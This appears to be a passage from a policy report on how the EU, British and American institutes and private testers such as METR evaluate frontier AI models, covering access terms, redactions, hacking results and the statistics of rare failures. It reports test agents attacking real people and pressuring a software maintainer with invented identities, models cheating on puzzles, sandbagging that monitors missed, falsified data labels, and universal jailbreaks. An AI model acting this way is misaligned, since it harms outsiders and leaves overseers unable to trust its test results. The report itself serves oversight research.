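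The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, has the strongest formal powers of any body discussed here. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate Europe-wide risks. It can demand access through an API (the interface that software uses to query a model) or other technical means, and can ask for source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these powers. Developers do not have to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model.

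Developers may sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Hurel and colleagues, signatories promise outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components and to versions without safeguards where appropriate, but the code does not define appropriate access. A developer might consider a week of queries sufficient while its evaluator wants months of on-site access.

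In the table, "not announced" means that the official statements described above do not cover the point.

| | US agreements with CAISI | AISI's access in Britain | EU national sandboxes | EU AI Office evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the firm give access? | No | No | No, but a firm that joins accepts supervision | Yes, on request |
| Access to what? | Models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards | Recent "core" models from three developers; some information about development | The system named in the sandbox plan | The model, through an API or other means, and source code |
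| For how long? | Not announced | Not announced | A limited time set in the plan | The Office sets a date by which access must begin |
| Who owns the results? | Not announced | Not announced | The Act has no specific rule | The Act has no specific rule |
| Who may publish? | Not announced | AISI publishes some results; terms not announced | Exit report: only if firm and authority agree. Annual report: the authority must publish it or a summary | No duty to publish; trade secrets protected |
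| Who else in government may see them? | Experts from other agencies take part | British and allied policymakers; limits not announced | The Commission and the Board see exit reports if the firm agrees | Confidentiality rules limit further sharing |
| Where are the terms public? | In NIST's summaries | In official descriptions | In the AI Act | In the AI Act |

The EU has put the most in writing but has little experience so far, while CAISI and AISI have tested dozens of models under terms that outsiders know mainly in outline. Neither case shows whether written rules or informal trust leads developers to share more. The blanks in the American and British columns show how little outsiders can check. For example, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI has promised a developer not to publish.

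### A tester that saw more than it could publish

The best-documented case of such limits involves a private tester, the nonprofit METR in Berkeley, California. METR has assessed Anthropic's models and internal research under several sets of terms, and it publishes a note on those terms with each report.

Before Claude Mythos 5.1's release, METR staff could query the model for ten business days and read its reasoning (METR, 2026). Their assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

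Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their review, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

The third arrangement went much further. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update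 on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and a company understand about the company's systems.

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised METR. It guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

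METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a summary of the redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

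Outsiders can therefore examine only part of the argument. One public measure is Anthropic's own index of its models' benchmark scores. METR estimated that progress on this index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses. Someone who sees only this evidence could reasonably be less confident than METR, whose staff had seen more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that scores for publicly available models alone are compatible with a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that scores for Anthropic's internal models rule this out.

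Anthropic made these extensive redactions after METR had seen deeply confidential data, under the one of METR's two sets of redaction terms that gave the company a narrower right to remove material. Under the other set, Anthropic could veto a whole review but changed nothing of substance, probably because METR had seen only the company's risk report. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness, since a company that shows its testers nothing sensitive has nothing to redact. Heavy redaction is not inevitable either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot study with four companies, including Anthropic, and METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it said so.

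METR's right to reveal that redactions exist partly solves the problem of silence that Dye describes. A reader who knows that important evidence is missing can ask for it, or at least treat the public version with caution. The same right would help a government tester, but neither CAISI nor AISI says in its public descriptions whether it has that right.

METR also saw a private version of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. The public statement is consistent with the best estimate but omits how close that estimate was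 to 2.

That omission mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for such acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Readers of the public version would have had trouble reaching that second conclusion themselves.

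On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report, and the company refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote on the company's behalf that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

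In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne acknowledged the case for not publishing trade secrets, but argued that a company could still show them in confidence to a committee with a duty to scrutinise AI. This argument answers Anthropic's stated reason, which concerns rival developers, not parliamentary committees. The company could still reply that each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

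### How much secrecy security requires

Anthropic's reasons for keeping some safety information from the public are that criminals could use some of it and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Hurel and colleagues develop the security argument further, identifying seven kinds of risk in giving outsiders access, including theft of the model, tampering, stolen login details, accidental leaks and access that continues after a test is over. The danger generally grows with the depth of access. A developer can stop a thief from querying the model with a tester's login by cancelling the account, but anyone who copies the weights can keep the model and strip out its safeguards.

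These concerns need not rule out deep access. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access each test requires, for a limited time, and dividing responsibility for security between the developer and the evaluator. Their severity ratings are indicative and come from expert discussion, so they are more useful for choosing precautions than for estimating how often evaluators cause leaks.

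Hurel and colleagues quote the British government's finding that evaluators "struggle to access the information they need" to assess AI systems well. They also cite a warning that overly strict access policies could concentrate power and stifle important research. Developers know their own models best, but commercial pressure and fast-paced work can give even a well-meaning company blind spots.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the weights, and much weaker for most findings about how a model fails. A description of the email assistant's fault is useful to an attacker until the developer fixes the fault, but after that there is little reason to keep the description from a data protection regulator. The regulator does not need the weights or the training budget to require longer tests of email tools. It is harder to decide what to keep secret when the question is how fast a developer is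 progressing, because the evidence may be trade secrets. METR could hardly have shown how fast Anthropic was progressing without using data that would interest Anthropic's competitors.

A developer may protect its model by showing the weights to a tester who works in a locked room and takes nothing away. Without notes, the tester can give a regulator little except an opinion. An agreement designed for regulatory learning would therefore have to specify what information leaves the room, such as a description of each failure detailed enough to reproduce it, and who receives it.

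### Who can make use of the findings

A government also needs people who can understand what it receives. The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. If each employee cost $250,000 including overheads, the American centre's $10 million a year would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

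METR's work at Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, which gives a rough idea of the staff time deep access requires. Doing the same twice a year at five developers would take 275 person-weeks, or about six full-time staff. AISI could manage that with a small fraction of its technical staff, while for a centre of 40 people it would be a serious but possible commitment. Money is therefore not the only reason governments lack this kind of knowledge. They also need developers to agree, and they need people with METR's skills, whom developers also want to hire.

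Keeping experienced people is also a problem, especially at the top of CAISI, the American centre. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly lost his job as director after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and ABC News reported in November that the head of CAISI's parent agency was filling in. AISI has had changes too, and in June 2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Turnover is especially damaging when much of the knowledge is confidential, because a newcomer cannot catch up by reading published reports.

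Both bodies have direct links to the top of government. In June, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. In the United States, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Outsiders would find it hard to detect either effect while the centre publishes nothing.

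An engineer assessing a system's robustness will probably choose a benchmark and a passing score, as Buscemi and colleagues observe, whereas a lawyer will start from the duties in the AI Act. Neither can easily judge the other's work. Even with detailed rules, a national authority could receive a complete exit report and still not know whether the firm had tested what the law requires.

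## What government testers have reported about frontier models

AISI and CAISI have published a great deal about how well AI models hack, and a fair amount about how hard it is to get past the models' safeguards. They have published much less about unprompted misbehaviour, and less still about everyday harms to users. Most of the evidence on misbehaviour dates from the second half of 2026, and some of it comes from a test that went wrong.

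### Joint tests in 2024 and repairs in 2025

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of its publications. It tested two of them jointly with its American counterpart, and the institutes published their findings on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December. Today's models are so much stronger that the scores are only of historical interest. But the institutes named the models they tested, which AISI did not always do later.

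In 2025 both institutes also helped OpenAI and Anthropic fix weaknesses. Some of this work dealt with the risk that an attacker takes over an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks for a user, and some dealt with the filters developers use to block misuse. In its blog post about the work, OpenAI described flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker act in the user's name on other websites. OpenAI's own security staff could presumably have found them too, but CAISI reported them, and OpenAI fixed them soon after.

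### Two years of British tests

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) summarises the institute's first two years of testing and covers more than 30 systems. In early 2024, the best models completed just over 10% of hacking tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience. By late 2025, the best models completed about half, and one model had solved some tasks that usually require ten years' experience.

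AISI found similar progress in biology. People without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a workable procedure were 4.7 times higher for those with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also ran simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%.

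The results on safeguards are more directly useful to a rulemaker. AISI's testers posed as attackers and looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a range of forbidden requests. They found one in every system they tested, but the effort required varied widely. An expert seeking help with biological misuse got past one leading model's safeguards in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Doing the same with another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new attack. Even within one model, an expert needed about five hours to unlock biological requests but only ten minutes to unlock other malicious ones.

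AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Safeguards seemed to be strong mainly where a developer had put money and effort into them. This gives regulators some reason to set requirements for safeguards directly, rather than rely on models becoming harder to misuse as they become more capable.

AISI did not name the models or their developers in its report, because it wanted to show trends rather than compare companies. A regulator could learn from the report that an expert had defeated one company's safeguards in ten minutes, but not which company it was.

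AISI also studied how AI affects the public, and found that more than a third of British citizens had used it for emotional support or social interaction. In large experiments, conversations with bigger models shifted people's political views further, and the techniques that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. It also surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and ran two randomised trials, and saw no sign so far that belief in misinformation had risen. These findings are about AI in general, so a regulator could not use them to decide whether a particular chatbot was fit for release.

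### Hacking tests in 2026

The AI Security Institute's best-known tests use cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into and take over without human help. The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small company's network, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

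AISI built a planned route into its test The Last Ones, included no active defenders, and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. The result did not surprise Anthropic, the model's developer, which had described the model as excellent at finding security flaws and, the Miami Herald reported, had limited its first use to certain companies.

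OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives success rates on expert puzzles of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. AISI had put Mythos Preview at 73% in April, so a gap of a few points between models means little.

AISI also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version, so the published record contains no independent evidence that the update worked.

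The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tracks progress by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. It estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which means nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, and a later version of Mythos completed both ranges that AISI was using at the time.

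In July, CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a week after its release. It finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target machine. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

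Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when the testers asked it to. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights within days, after which nobody could reliably add safeguards. The American models did better in the hacking tests partly because their developers had switched off safeguards that the public versions have.

The newest and most striking result comes from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which it had built by autumn to imitate the network of a company doing sensitive research. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The work took five months. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger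 security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in.

AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November with its cyber safeguards off. The model solved the cyber range in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, although it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

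Succeeding in 12 out of 12 attempts does not prove near-perfect reliability, because a model with a 78% success rate would do so in about one in 20 sets of 12 attempts. However, the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be luck. AISI also reported that both Astra models went beyond applying known techniques. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges.

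Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the main limits of AISI's test. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold. The test therefore measured how well they move through a network more than how well they break into one. Nobody monitored or defended the network, and it was smaller than most companies' networks. But AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be capable of more than the test required.

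OpenAI told the Guardian that it launched the model with tighter safeguards for risky cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. OpenAI took these steps after the test, but the test may not have prompted them, since the company had already been preparing for models this capable.

A private tester, Irregular, reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, and that it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This need not contradict AISI's findings, since Zero Energy had no human defenders to evade. Each tester's definition of "hardened" matters because OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability, the highest level on its scale, includes new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

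### Misbehaviour that nobody asked for

Until 2026, AISI had little to report about what models do unprompted. In its trends report, AISI described searching for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Models could sandbag when instructed to, but when AISI used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 records of its past tests, it found no model that reasoned openly about doing so on its own initiative. AISI acknowledged that models might be sandbagging in ways its monitor could not detect. In a few cases, a model noticed that it was being tested and behaved differently.

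The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes AISI findings from July 2026. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to solve hacking puzzles under clear rules, and all five sometimes took shortcuts or broke the rules. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases. This may be more useful to a regulator than a hacking score, because a model that ignores the rules of a puzzle might also ignore the limits that a bank or hospital sets for it. But puzzles invite trickery more than office work does, so regulators should not assume the same rate there.

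The most serious evidence came from an accident later that month, when the AI Security Institute (AISI) was running one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

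Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so a single bad run may have led to several others. AISI had also misconfigured some of the tasks, which led agents to believe wrongly that there was no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

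AISI's general security monitoring detected the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff contained it within about an hour. AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, AISI tested it for the same behaviour in a scenario simulated entirely by other AI models, so that none of Astra's actions could reach the real world. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model again went beyond its task, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Astra ran attacks in 29.2% of the simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that would normally block such actions, so the figure measures what the model attempts, not what a customer would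 see. The behaviour comes close to a failure mode in the strict sense, because AISI turned a one-off accident into a test it can repeat on the next model.

Developers also make such discoveries themselves. In November, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the model had underperformed on safety research tasks without anyone asking it to, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. AISI had searched for this behaviour in older models and not found it. OpenAI was better placed to discover it because it could watch the model at work inside the company every day.

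### System cards and the institutes' accounts

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, documents released with a new model. These cards and the institutes' reports sometimes give very different impressions of the same model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. AISI had tested Astra before its release and found that it exceeded its scope more often than Sol. The public did not see that finding until AISI published it on 28 September, 25 days after the system card.

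Both results can be right, because ordinary coding tasks rarely give a model a reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI gave Astra a hacking challenge with the filters off. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. A company that uses Astra to write routine software should probably give more weight to OpenAI's result, while one that uses it for security testing should worry about AISI's.

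The case fits the prediction from models of voluntary disclosure that developers will report fewer serious failures than independent testers do. But OpenAI also volunteered bad news in the card. It disclosed that Astra was its first released model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, that Astra's written reasoning had become less likely to contain incriminating information, and that Astra could underperform in tests undetected when instructed to do so.

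OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in the card it published on 17 November, and two weeks later AISI said that its own results supported the rating. AISI mainly provided independent confirmation. OpenAI had written before GPT-6 Astra's release that its preliminary tests could not rule out Critical capability.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and AISI's two public reports on the model differ most in what they cover. The card includes tests of conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and violence, and of how the model treats users under 18. Both AISI reports concern hacking. The public therefore has to rely on the developer for information about the harms that a parent or a consumer regulator would ask about first.

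### Who knew first, and who was told

The table groups the main findings by type and gives the most plausible answer to whether the developer could have made each one alone. The last column lists only recipients that the institutes or governments have named.

| Finding | Kind | Who learned it first | Could the developer have found it alone? | Named recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover flaws in ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Safeguards | CAISI | Probably, but it had not | OpenAI |
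| Universal jailbreaks in every system, to 2025 | Safeguards | AISI, for the new attacks | Often, with enough expert time | Developers |
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Capability | Anthropic | Yes, and it did | The public |
| GPT-5.5 jailbreak | Safeguards | AISI | Probably, given six hours of similar work | OpenAI |
| Cheating by five models | Propensity | Unclear | Yes, by reading its own test records | The public |
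| Attacks on real people in July 2026 | Propensity | AISI | Perhaps, in tests of its own | GitHub, others affected, both developers |
| GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks | Propensity | AISI, on the public evidence | Yes, with similar simulations | The public, after release |
| Zero Energy result | Capability | OpenAI suspected it; AISI confirmed it | Largely, though it lacked this range | The public, after release |

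None of these findings required a government's legal powers, and few required secret knowledge. AISI and CAISI mostly contributed expert time and a willingness to investigate. The clearest exceptions are probably in biology and weapons, where governments know things that companies do not and the institutes publish least.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that AISI's findings feed into work with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts, but does not name any regulator as a recipient. It also says that regulators can respond flexibly to new capabilities, but does not mention any arrangement for sending them AISI's results. The NCSC, which helped with Zero Energy, advises organisations on security and is not a regulator. Regulators can read what AISI publishes, and may receive private briefings, but a financial regulator would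 have to ask to find out which model the ten-minute attack had worked on.

### Why hacking dominates the record

Hacking is unusually easy to score. The tester hides a string of text in a network, and the model either finds it or does not. To score misbehaviour, somebody has to judge what the model was trying to do. Misbehaviour may also be rare. If a model attacks an outsider in one session out of a thousand, 122 runs have only an 11% chance of showing it. A tester also has to give the model enough freedom to misbehave, and after July AISI became much more careful about doing that on the open internet. A simulation removes the danger, but the model may detect that it is in one.

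Everyday harms take longer to appear. AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra for the Zero Energy test. Four days is too short to find out whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier, because that requires following a large group of users for weeks or months.

The institutes' emphasis on national security also favours testing safeguards over studying social effects, as do developers' interests. A developer gains more from free expert attacks on its safeguards than from a government study of its effect on teenagers. AISI's list of publications labels 13 posts as the work of its red team and five as research on human influence, a category that covers topics such as flattery and whether chatbots admit to being AI. Many posts have no such label, so these counts are only a rough guide to the balance. The five posts on human influence are general research, not checks on a particular model before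 release.

### The halt in American publication

CAISI published less than AISI even before its reported pause. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while the government carried out a new executive order.

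The order, signed on 2 June, required the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies to create a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models. According to a summary in a 26 June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when developers and researchers may see the assessments.

Testers have reasonable grounds for some secrecy. Developers can train a model on any test whose questions become public, which ruins the test. A hostile government can use a report that identifies the best model for attacking networks to choose which one to steal. Ted Budd, the Republican senator who wrote the letter, wanted CAISI to keep publishing but accepted that theft by adversaries and tampering by foreign states were real risks. He also thought the NSA's expertise was critical to dealing with them.

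These arguments are strongest for test questions and details of attacks. AISI published the Zero Energy result with the models' names, success rates and costs, but without instructions for repeating the attack. Naming the models revealed little, because OpenAI had already announced that they were Critical.

Budd argued that public results help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in China's DeepSeek models helps American businesses avoid unsafe products. ABC News contrasted AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets standards. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

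Other critics worried more about the centre's independence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the halt to the removal of Collin Burns as director and to the Commerce Department's unexplained deletion in May of a web page about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It concludes that American vetting has little influence on what happens to AI models. The White House did not answer ABC News's specific questions about the centre.

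The halt was only partial, since the joint report on Kimi K3 appeared on NIST's website on 23 July, six weeks after the Wall Street Journal's story, and NIST updated it in August. Like the DeepSeek evaluations, it covered a Chinese model that anyone could already use, so CAISI had no American developer's confidence to protect. One report written with a foreign partner does not establish that the centre now publishes only on foreign models. But American state officials who want a government's test results for GPT-6.2 Astra have to use the British ones.

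## What experiments show about the reach of pre-release tests

A model that takes over AISI's hardest simulated network in every run clearly has the skill to do so. A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that four models from Anthropic and OpenAI did not sabotage AI safety research when given opportunities to do so. The models may have no tendency to sabotage research, or they may do it too rarely for the test to catch, only when they are confident of getting away with it, or only in a setting more realistic than the simulated office. Tests of ability may also miss some of what a model can do if the tester stops too early.

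### Rare failures

If a model fails once in every 10,000 uses, a tester who runs it 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure (1 − 0.9999^1,000). Ten million uses after release would produce about 1,000 failures.

A tester who sees no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

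| Test runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure | Upper bound on the failure rate if all runs are clean | Failures this bound allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.003% | 300 |

The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. A thousand runs of one prompt can establish how the model responds to that prompt, but they provide little information about the millions of other prompts users will write.

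Apollo Research, a private tester that looks for deception by AI models, ran GPT-6 Astra enough times to catch a rare failure. According to OpenAI, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Apollo had caught GPT-5.6 Sol doing the same in 36 of 100 runs. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had a 16% chance of catching Astra even once. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the rate for that version of the task below 0.015%.

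Testers can sometimes estimate a risk before they have seen any failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues worked out how likely each prompt was to draw out a dangerous answer, such as a recipe for a toxic gas, even if the model usually refused. A few prompts are much riskier than the rest, and the risk of the worst one grows predictably as the number of prompts increases. The researchers extrapolated from the ten riskiest prompts in a small test to a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

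A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, but much better than reporting zero. Across all their forecasts of the worst prompt, Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They tested Claude models from 2024. They also assumed that prompts after release would come from the same source as the test prompts, which would not be true if attackers learned from their failures.

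Finding actual examples of a rare failure still takes many queries. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing realistic transcripts of a chosen behaviour with as few queries as possible. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour appears and then trains a copy of the model on those examples. The baseline still relies on brute force to find the first examples, which is most of the effort when a failure occurs once in a million uses.

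### Incomplete elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability in a test, through prompts, tools and computing time. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), AISI admitted that it was still far from being able to claim that it could draw out as much ability as a well-motivated user might.

Test results depend heavily on how much computing time a model is given. AISI measures this in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and most tests stop a model when it reaches a fixed number. For *More compute, more capability* (2026), AISI ran models on the same tasks with low and high limits. With 2.5 million tokens per hacking task, the best models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they achieved the same success rate on tasks that take an expert about 14 hours.

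The low limit also made progress look slower than it was. AISI had used 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimated that the length of these tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with the higher limit, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Every model that completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated small-company network, needed at least 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that every model failed.

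AISI and Irregular had found signs of this earlier, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026). About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, and none cost more than $60. A hundred tasks with ten attempts each would therefore cost about $10,000, which a safety institute can easily afford. Time may be the tighter limit in the days before a release.

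More computing does not improve scores on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. METR (2026) concludes that a raw score is enough where more computing barely changes it, but that testers need to account for the amount of computing used where scores are still rising. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a time limit or a cap on the number of steps can also make scores appear to plateau.

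A model can also score low for more mundane reasons, such as refusing a task or being given faulty tools. AISI found both problems when it reviewed 6,390 records of its own tests for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Both count as failures in a table of pass rates, but neither is evidence that the model lacks the skill.

Most of these errors make a model look weaker than it is, but some make it look stronger. Testers who refine their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring will overestimate the model. Cheating can have the same effect, and the AI Security Institute found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations in 2026.

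### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model with this ability may behave differently in a test, which can mislead testers no matter how many times they run the test.

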